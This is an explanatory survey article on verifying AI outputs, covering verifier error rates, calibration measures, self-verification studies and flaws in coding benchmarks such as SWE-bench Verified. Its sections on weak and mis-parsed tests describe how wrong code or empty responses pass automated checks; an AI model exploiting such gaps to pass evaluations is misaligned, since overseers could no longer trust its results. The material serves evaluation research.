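# Checking AI-generated outputs: external verification, self-assessment and confidence scores

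## What it means to check an AI output

Checking an AI output means deciding whether a piece of code, text or reasoning from an AI model is correct enough to use. People have long done this by reading or running the output, and they often still do. But generating output now costs far less than having people check it. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out 24 investment-banking tasks from a set that takes a junior banker an average of five hours per task. The runs cost a total of $14.36 in model fees. Two practising bankers and a senior reviewer judged the results against 2,464 criteria, and the annotation budget could not cover more than 24 tasks. Software, including other AI models, therefore now does much of the checking, and researchers disagree about which automated checks to trust.

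A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and returns `None` if the list is empty. The model writes:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The function works on `[2, 4, 6]` and crashes on an empty list, because it divides by a length of zero. Here are three responses to it:

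- A test calls `average([])`, expects `None`, and gets a division-by-zero error.
- A reviewer comments: "Line 2 divides by `len(numbers)`, which is 0 for an empty list. You asked for `None` there."
- A model, asked how sure it is that the function is right, answers "85% confident".

The model that wrote the function is the generator. The programmer's request, including the part about empty lists, is the specification, the statement of what a correct output must do or say. A verifier is anything that examines the output and returns a decision on it, called the verdict. Test suites, proof checkers, other models and people can all be verifiers. The verdict is usually accept or reject, though some verifiers can also abstain when the evidence is inconclusive. Two common special cases are self-verification, in which a model judges its own output, usually in a second pass, and the LLM judge, a language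 model prompted or trained to grade outputs.

The test and the reviewer both reject the function, and both supply a located defect. A located defect is a specific error that someone else can check, given with its place and the requirement, fact or rule it breaks. Here, anyone can rerun the test on the empty list or read line 2. A located defect can still be mistaken. If the programmer had never mentioned empty lists, the test would enforce a requirement that its author had made up.

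The "85% confident" is a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the output is to be correct. It doesn't indicate what might be wrong, so the programmer learns nothing about empty lists from it. The score becomes a verdict only when somebody sets a threshold, and a rule of "accept above 80%" would accept this broken function. What the score means also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence before a model starts reasoning, which estimates its chance of solving the question, from confidence after it has answered, which estimates whether that particular answer is right.

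A program can detect an error without locating it. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in financial statements, includes a rule-based checker that tests 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. When the checker correctly detected an error, it identified the right field 62.6% of the time, since an equation that doesn't balance shows that some term is wrong but not which one. The checker caught every error in the links between statements but only 31% of arithmetic errors, because it misses any error, however large, in a relationship it doesn't test.

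An output should be accepted only if it meets every part of its specification, so one real defect is enough to reject it. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to scientific claims, requiring the evidence to support every constraint a claim asserts. They suspected that models check only the most prominent constraint, so they wrote false claims with a main point the evidence supported and an error in a less prominent part. All eight commercial models they tested rejected these less often than ordinary false claims. On claims about charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of the ordinary false claims but 60.6% of the new ones.

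### False accepts and false rejects

A verifier makes a false accept when it accepts a wrong output, and a false reject when it rejects a correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of each from grading maths answers. One problem asked for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure. A model answered 0.028672, and a rule-based checker rejected this because the answer key had the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. On another problem, an LLM judge accepted a malformed solution that had miscopied the sum it was supposed to compute. Across 500 problems, the rule-based checker made 52 false rejects and no false accepts, while the judge made 81 false rejects and 168 false accepts.

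False rejects can be subtler than a failure to match a fraction with its decimal form. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests models on advanced proofs, describes verifiers that reject a valid proof for skipping a routine step or using a different but equivalent definition. In one case, a verifier rejected a proof that built a standard family of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both generate the same family.

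The papers use the word "positive" in opposite senses. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a positive verdict means the verifier accepts the solution, so a false positive is a wrong solution that it accepted. *AdvancedMathBench* uses the word in the same way, as does *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), whose example is code that passes its unit tests but still has subtle bugs. Other work treats the verifier as a fault detector, so a positive is a fault found. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using models to check economic theory, a false positive is a spurious objection to sound work and a false negative is a failure to refute a wrong claim. Dücker and colleagues likewise build their main score around the criteria that an output fails to meet. A low false-positive rate can therefore mean either that the verifier accepts little bad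 work or that it rejects little good work.

*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) avoids this by using the terms false certification and false rejection. It also leaves cases with no verdict out of both error counts. This seems right, because a verifier that returns no verdict is unhelpful but has not certified a bad output.

### What an accept is worth

For someone relying on a verifier, the practical question is how many of the outputs it accepts are correct. Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, a the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Of all outputs, a fraction pa is correct and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and passes anyway. Dividing the correct accepted outputs by all the accepted outputs gives:

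share of accepted outputs that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

If a generator produces 1,000 outputs with p = 0.7, 700 are correct, and a verifier with a = 0.9 accepts 630 of those. If f = 0.45, the verifier also accepts 135 of the 300 wrong outputs, so 630 of the 765 accepted outputs are correct, or about 82%. If f = 0.1, it accepts only 30 wrong outputs, and the share rises to 630 of 660, or about 95%. Improving a helps much less here. With f still at 0.45, a verifier that accepted every correct output would only reach about 84%. A low a mainly means that the verifier discards more correct outputs, 70 of them at a = 0.9.

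*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and restates it in odds. An accept multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a/f. In the example, the odds start at 7 to 3. An accept doubles them to 14 to 3 if f = 0.45, and multiplies them by 9, to 21 to 1, if f = 0.1. If a equals f, the verdict carries no information and the odds don't change. Two accepts in a row multiply the odds twice, so two of the weaker verifiers would raise them to 28 to 3, a probability of about 90%. This only works if the two checks' errors are independent given whether the output is correct, which is a demanding condition for two models that may misread a specification in the same way.

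Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the share of accepted outputs that are correct, minus p. In the example, the gain is about 12 percentage points for the weaker verifier and 25 for the stronger one. To test whether this predicts what happens when a generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts, they ran that procedure on 144 pairs of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem. The calculated gain tracked the measured improvement, more closely at ten attempts than at three. However, a and f are specific to the outputs they were measured on, and a verifier can do better or worse on another generator's work.

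Results also depend heavily on p, and a verifier's rejections can be much less reliable than its acceptances. *HALLMARK* (2026) studies tools that look for invented references in papers, where perhaps 2% of entries are fake. At that rate, about one in every 6 to 10 entries flagged by the best tools is actually fake. For the most aggressive tools, it is fewer than one in 35, even though they detect at least 87% of the fakes. This happens because genuine references far outnumber fake ones. If the stronger verifier from the example checks 1,000 references, of which 20 are fake, it rejects 18 of the fakes and 98 of the 980 genuine ones, so only about 16% of its rejections are correct. Of the 884 references it accepts, 882 are genuine. The verifier is therefore more useful for producing a bibliography with few fakes than for producing a short list of likely fakes.

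Accuracy alone doesn't show how many faults a verifier finds. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, the human judges found that the agents had met 66.3% of the criteria, so a verifier that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding a single fault. Papers also divide by different totals when they calculate error rates. The LLM judge with 168 false accepts on 500 maths problems falsely accepted 33.6% of all answers, but f is the share of wrong answers that it accepted. The judge falsely rejected 81 correct answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong and f was at least 40%.

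In practice, a can also be far below 0.9. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the correct outputs and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the wrong ones, so f was between about 4% and 21%. A program can easily get a low f by rejecting nearly everything. On one group of tasks, the programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the outputs that the benchmark used as attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of the correct outputs.

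Making a verifier stricter usually lowers both a and f, and plotting one against the other as strictness varies gives an ROC curve. Liu and colleagues found that instructing Gemini 3.0 Flash to check claims more strictly moved it along such a curve, towards the point where Claude Sonnet 4.5 already sat. They conclude that the two models differ mainly in how readily they accept a claim, and much less in how well they can reason about one.

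### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score has no accepts and rejects to count until someone picks a threshold, so researchers assess it with different measures. They look for two properties. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency: of the answers to which a model gives 80%, about 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones. These are the usual measures:

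- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size; 0 is best.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0; lower is better.
- AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

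ECE measures only calibration, AUROC measures only discrimination, and the Brier score reflects both. A model can do well on one property and fail on the other. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. A threshold would accept either all 100 answers or none, and accepting them all would leave accuracy at 70%. A second model with the same accuracy might report 99% confidence on each right answer and 98% on each wrong one. It would be badly overconfident, but a threshold between the two values would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

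| Confidence on 70 right and 30 wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 99% on right answers, 98% on wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second model is easier to repair. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them can fix the calibration and leave the discrimination intact. Rescaling can't make a constant 70% informative about individual answers.

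Real models can come close to stating the same confidence for every answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones. The team then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for calibration. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, so reporting only the ECE would have made the training look successful.

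Another weakness of the ECE is that its value depends on how the analyst groups the answers, as Brom (2026) notes in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. The second model in the table has an ECE of 0.29 if its 98% and 99% answers share a group and 0.30 if they do not. The difference is trivial here, but it is a reason not to compare figures from different groupings too finely. Brom also stresses that calibration describes groups of predictions, not individual ones. An "85% confident" rating on the broken averaging function is therefore no evidence of bad calibration. A model that is right on 85 out of every 100 such functions is wrong on the other 15, and this may be one of them.

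### SWE-bench Verified

Several studies of checking use the same coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks are based on GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it writes a patch. The benchmark then runs the project's own tests, which the agent has not seen. The patch must pass tests that failed before the human fix, as well as tests that already passed, which check that it has broken nothing else. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, according to Harbor, a framework for running such benchmarks. To create the Verified set, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of them for vague issues and unfair tests, with three people reviewing each task (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*,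 report that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the selected tasks in under an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. The screening did not remove every problem, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Four views on what to rely on

People who work on checking disagree about how to achieve a low f without losing too many correct outputs. Some hold that correctness has to be established outside the model, through tests that run the output or proofs that a program can check. Others think a model's own confidence predicts its mistakes well enough to decide which outputs to accept and which to examine more closely. A third group relies on a second model to look for specific errors, either in a chain of reasoning or in a text compared with its sources. Still others hold that human experts remain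 the standard, because in many fields only they can judge whether an output is right, and every automated check ultimately depends on their judgement.

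## The view that correctness must be tested or proved outside the model

On this view, a model may propose answers, but a procedure outside the model must determine whether they are correct. Its best-known advocates are Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and Kaya Stechly, who study planning and reasoning at Arizona State University. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argues that language models are very good at generating candidate solutions but can't guarantee that any of them works. He would therefore have an external verifier check each plan the model drafts. If a plan fails, the verifier's criticism goes into the next prompt, and the process repeats until the verifier certifies a plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam, Stechly and others call this arrangement LLM-Modulo in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They also suggest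 using models as sources of approximate knowledge about a task.

They prefer a sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong output (f = 0). Every accepted output is then correct, however weak the generator is. A weak generator only makes the loop run longer or end without an answer. Kambhampati concedes that it isn't feasible to write sound verifiers for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. He thinks this makes it easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic of such tasks, and he would have human experts in the loop where no formal verifier exists.

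Many researchers had hoped that models could check their own answers, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Complexity theory supports this for many problems. For example, colouring a map so that no two neighbours match can take a long search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each border. Kambhampati and his co-authors reply that this describes the work an algorithm has to do. If a language model mostly retrieves something close to its training data, a task that is easy for an algorithm need not be easy for the model.

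### GPT-4 as a checker of its own answers

To test this, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, compared GPT-4's checks of its own answers with those of sound verifiers. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 100 problems from each of four tasks:

- Game of 24: combine four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The sound verifier is SymPy, a mathematics library, which evaluates the expression.
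- Graph colouring: assign a limited number of colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A short loop checks both ends of every connection.
- Blocksworld: plan a series of moves that rearranges some blocks into a required arrangement. A program called VAL follows the plan and checks that each move is allowed and that the last one reaches the goal.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same kind of problem with the familiar words replaced, so that an action might be called "succumb".

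In the self-checking condition, GPT-4 answered a problem, then judged and criticised its answer in response to a separate prompt. If it judged the answer correct, the loop stopped. Otherwise its criticism went into a new prompt with the full history of attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a sound verifier judged the answers instead, and its feedback was either only that the answer was wrong or also what the first error was. In a version without feedback, GPT-4 got the original question repeatedly until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

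| Problems solved out of 100 | First answer only | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier, "wrong" only | Sound verifier, first error named | Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 scored lower after checking its own work than it did with its first answer. Two of those drops were only two and four problems, so most of the evidence of harm comes from graph colouring. Self-checking clearly helped in Blocksworld. The sound verifier improved the score on every task.

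Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's error rates as a verifier:

| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

The false rejections explain the collapse in graph colouring. GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its correct colourings and continued until it ran out of rounds, ending with worse ones. It accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so the colourings it accepted were slightly less likely to be correct than those it rejected, although five cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. In Mystery Blocksworld, 79.6% of GPT-4's verdicts were right, but only because most of the plans were wrong and it rejected almost all of them.

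The model's criticisms were often wrong too. In graph colouring, they cited connections that didn't exist, and in the planning tasks, they misjudged whether a move was allowed. When given Game of 24 expressions that all equalled 24, the model calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes rejected an expression after calculating its value correctly.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from making enough guesses and having a sound verifier pick out the correct ones. Results on three of the tasks support this. In Blocksworld, however, feedback that named the first error helped the generator, raising the score from 60 to 87, compared with 68 for fresh attempts.

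Fresh attempts also have limits. GPT-4 solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems in at least one of 15 attempts. If it had a 40% chance on every problem and its attempts were independent, that figure would be more than 99.9%. GPT-4 evidently solved some problems easily and others hardly ever, and a verifier can't select a correct answer that the generator never produces.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information. According to Stechly and colleagues, the tests covered school maths problems, common-sense questions and questions that require combining several facts. The models struggled to correct their reasoning, and their accuracy sometimes fell. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with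 Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes the outcome more strongly, as a drop on every benchmark.

Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well current models check themselves. The case for sound verifiers doesn't depend on those rates, because a program that evaluates an arithmetic expression is just as reliable when the generator changes. But Stechly and colleagues chose tasks with exact verifiers, and most work that people give to AI models doesn't come with one. For real applications, Stechly and colleagues expect several partial critics to each check the criteria they can, with agreement among them counting as verification. Such agreement is a much weaker guarantee than VAL gives for a plan.

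### What a pass guarantees

Programmers have several ways to check code outside the model, and a pass means something different in each. The simplest is a unit test, which runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test of the averaging function that should return `None` for an empty list might call `average([2, 4, 6])` and expect 4. A pass shows that the code gave the expected result for this input, but not that it would do so for any other, such as an empty list.

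In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend having people check test cases and measuring the tests' quality, for example by coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. High coverage is weak evidence by itself. The broken averaging function has a one-line body, so the test on `[2, 4, 6]` covers all of it but still misses the crash.

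Property-based testing replaces chosen examples with a rule that should hold for every input. For the averaging function, the rule might be that an empty list gives `None` and that the average of any other list lies between its smallest and largest numbers. A tool generates many lists and checks the rule on each. When it finds a failure, it usually looks for a simpler one, so here it would probably report the empty list. A pass means only that none of the generated inputs broke the rule. The rule can also be weaker than the specification. For example, a function that returns `None` for an empty list and the first number of any other list would pass.

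Fuzzing also relies on generated inputs. In basic fuzzing, the tester watches for crashes. If a trusted implementation exists, the tester can instead run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results, without writing down expected answers. The inputs must be able to reveal a difference. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Testing it on negative numbers alone can't distinguish it from a function that always returns 0. They found that KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write low-level code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its fuzzing left out too many kinds of input.

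Type checkers and other static analysers examine code without running it, so their conclusions can cover every input. A type checker verifies that each value has the kind the code declares, for instance that `average` receives a list of numbers and returns either a number or `None`. The broken function passes because whenever it returns anything, it returns a number. Another analyser might trace the possible values of `len(numbers)` and warn that it could be 0. If an analyser is sound for some class of error, a pass rules out that class. Many practical analysers give up soundness to reduce false alarms, so they can pass code that still contains the errors they look for.

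A formal proof can cover every input and much richer requirements. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the programmer writes conditions that must hold before and after a function runs. Dafny turns the code and the conditions into logical formulas, and an automated solver tries to prove them. In Lean, a proof assistant, a person or a model writes the proof. Lean expands it into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel should reject faulty proofs however unreliable their author is, so the reader has to trust only the kernel and the logic it implements. Dafny's users have to trust more software, since an error in the translation or the solver could let a false claim through.

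If a proof passes, the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. For a program, this means that the code, as the system models it, meets the stated conditions on every input. Tests can establish that only if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all.

### Tests that accept wrong code

The main objection to this view is that a check is only as good as its specification. Someone has to choose the expected results, the rule, the types or the theorem, and a verifier can correctly check outputs against that choice and still accept ones that nobody wants. Zhu and colleagues found an extreme case in τ-bench, a benchmark whose tasks include changing airline bookings. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A program that returned an empty response to every request received credit for those and scored 38%, while an agent based on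 GPT-4o scored 35%.

Much of the evidence on software tests comes from SWE-bench Verified. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for its tasks and those of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. They ran each new test on the project with the human fix (the reference patch) and again with an agent's patch. Where the results differed, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches by hand. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test used only data with gaps in both x and y. An agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only x had gaps.

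*UTBoost* identified 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed the new tests. In SWE-bench Lite, 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) failed, across 23 tasks. The paper's overall totals are higher, at 169 wrong patches in Verified and 176 in Lite, because the team also repaired the script that reads the test logs. That script couldn't handle entries that ran over two lines, and in one Django task it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. The repaired script exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified. Nearly half of the 169 had therefore passed because the original script misread the test results, and better tests alone would not have caught them.

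A later project with some of the same members found many more. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. First, GPT-5 wrote tests based on the issue and the reference patch. Static analysis then identified the lines that the reference patch affected, and GPT-5 added tests for any lines not yet covered. Next, GPT-5 wrote mutants, which were versions of the reference patch with a subtle fault that still passed the original tests. Whenever a mutant also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it.

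The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The added tests rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with 198 without the mutants. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed an edge case.

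Some of these rejections depend on how one reads the issue. The main example in *SWE-ABS* is a Django issue about passing a database password to another program through an environment variable. The reference patch first converts the password to text, because environment variables must be text. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion, so they work for ordinary passwords but fail if the password is configured as a number. Yu, Cao and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. But the issue as they summarise it asks only for the new way of passing the password, and a developer could reasonably say that a password should already be text. The 19.8% is therefore a good estimate of how often patches fail a careful set of tests, but probably a somewhat high estimate of how often they fail to do what the issue asked.

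### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to remove unfair tests, and later audited the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests enforced particular implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

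One of the over-strict tests comes from the code-checking program Pylint. The issue was a request for Pylint to read Python's type annotations when drawing diagrams. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before its behaviour is tested. In another case, the human developers had fixed three problems with a function in SymPy at once. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the others.

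The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models did badly on them. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and the other 362 may well have fewer over-strict tests. People sometimes quote the figure as if it applied to the whole benchmark. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, states that nearly 60% of the benchmark's tests are flawed. The 28.4% from *UTBoost* is the share of accepted patches that were incorrect, on 23 tasks with known weaknesses, but *SWE-Cycle* cites it as the share of incorrect patches that the tests accept.

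An unfair test also makes a pass harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1, so the model seems to have passed by remembering the project's history.

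OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks broken, and the engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

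The faults in SWE-bench Pro include tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak because they have low coverage. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so if around 30% of it is broken, they must have passed a fair number of broken tasks. Some of those passes are probably incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch.

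Both kinds of error occur because the projects' developers wrote their tests to check one particular change, which they could see. OpenAI and Yu, Cao and colleagues both point out that such tests were never meant to separate all correct solutions from all incorrect ones. Tests written for that purpose might do better, but passing them still wouldn't show that a patch is acceptable, since maintainers also reject patches that pass every test.

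### The cost of stronger tests

One reply to the objection is to write better tests, and *SWE-ABS* shows that models can do this for about $2.50 per task. But a model that sees the reference patch while writing tests tends to treat the patch's details as requirements. One generated test for the astronomy library Astropy passed only if an error message had the exact wording expected. The pipeline includes a step to loosen such tests, and the revised version checked only that the message mentioned the expected and actual columns.

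After that step, Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the generated tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that still demanded details of the reference patch. They corrected those tests by hand. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks with an over-strict test. The share of correct patches that those tests would have rejected could be higher or lower. Without the 53 tasks, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15% of the total, so the finding that many passing patches fail stronger tests doesn't depend on the manual corrections.

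The manual work limits how widely this approach can be used. It also needs a reference patch, which exists for a benchmark but not for a feature nobody has written yet. Without one, the test writer has to work from the request alone, and if the request is vague, the tests will contain guesses.

Guan and colleagues think fixed test scripts are too rigid for agents that work independently. They propose SWE-Judge, an AI agent that lists requirements based on the issue and the official patch, reviews the code against them, runs tests, and reads the raw logs instead of relying on a pass or fail result. This could accept a valid solution that a script would reject over a function name. The test run still provides evidence from outside the model, but a language model interprets that evidence and decides what the requirements are and whether the code meets them. External checks were meant to avoid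 this reliance on a model's judgment.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Formal proof removes the problem of untested inputs, but someone still has to state the right theorem. Suppose a programmer translates the averaging function into Lean and wants to prove it correct. The definition and the theorem, without its proof, might look like this:

```lean
def average (xs : List Rat) : Rat := xs.sum / xs.length

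theorem average_correct (xs : List Rat) :
    average xs * xs.length = xs.sum
```

`Rat` is Lean's type for fractions. The theorem states that, for every list, the average multiplied by the length equals the sum. This is true and looks like a reasonable definition of an average, but it omits the original requirement to return `None` for an empty list. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so `average []` is 0 and the equation becomes 0 = 0. The Python function crashes on an empty list instead, so it would still be broken even though the kernel had correctly accepted the proof.

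A theorem can fail to express what was intended in other ways. If its assumptions contradict each other, for instance by requiring a number to be both above 5 and below 3, then any conclusion follows, because no number satisfies them. A condition can also be too weak. If a specification only requires a sorting function's output to be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input would rule this out. Lean can automatically detect some gaps, such as an unfinished proof that uses the placeholder `sorry`, but not a requirement that was left out of the file.

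Defenders of formal proof can reply that reading a theorem is usually far less work than checking its proof. This reply is strong for mathematics. A well-known conjecture may take a few lines to state and hundreds of pages to prove, and specialists can compare those lines with the accepted formulation, as long as they also look up the definitions behind them. The reply is weaker for software, where a full specification can be nearly as long as the program and people may not have agreed on it beforehand.

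Mathematicians now have to check AI-generated results on a large scale. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, a mathematician still needs to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim in the text. Manuscripts without one take much longer to check because someone also has to verify the argument.

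## The view that a model's own confidence is a usable signal

Most questions people ask an AI model come without tests, a theorem or an answer key. When someone asks whether two medicines interact, for example, a program has nothing to check the answer against, but the model can still give a confidence score. Supporters of this view claim that right answers usually score higher than wrong ones, not that a high score proves an answer correct. People with limited time can therefore concentrate on the answers with the lowest scores. Scores are also easy to collect, because asking for one can take a single extra line in the prompt and nobody has to write a specification or find a reference answer.

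Much of this work goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), who reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models can often predict which questions they will answer correctly. They tested models that predate ChatGPT, so their measurements are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use their methods.

### Ways to obtain a confidence score

One source of confidence is the probability that a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. For longer answers, researchers multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, or average their logarithms so that long answers don't score lower just for their length. Finlay and colleagues point out that these probabilities concern individual tokens, while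 users want to know whether the whole answer is correct. For example, a model may consistently place the 1904 Olympics in St Louis but divide its probability between "St Louis" and "They took place in St Louis", so that each wording looks doubtful.

Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability that the model gave to "true" as the score. This score depends much less on the answer's wording than the probability of the answer's text does, because the model only chooses between two labels. But the same model makes this second judgement, so it may repeat the misconception behind a wrong answer.

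The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it as a percentage. The model outputs the score as ordinary text, such as "85%", so anyone who can prompt the model can collect it. Researchers call this verbalized confidence.

Another option is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the score. If eight of ten samples match, the score is 80%. The answers can differ because models usually pick each token partly at random. This method works well when answers are numbers or letters, but with free text someone has to decide which answers match.

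Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), addresses this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning. "St Louis" and "They took place in St Louis" go into one group, and "Paris" goes into another. In the simplest version, p is the share of samples in each group, and the score is −Σ p log p, summed over the groups. Suppose that eight of ten samples mean St Louis and two mean Paris. With natural logarithms, the entropy is:

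−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50

If the ten samples split into groups of four, three and three instead, it is:

−(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3) = 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09

Higher entropy means more uncertainty. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. Entropy can also distinguish between sets of answers with the same level of agreement. If four samples match and the other six all differ from one another, agreement is 40%, as in the four-three-three split, but entropy is higher, at 1.75.

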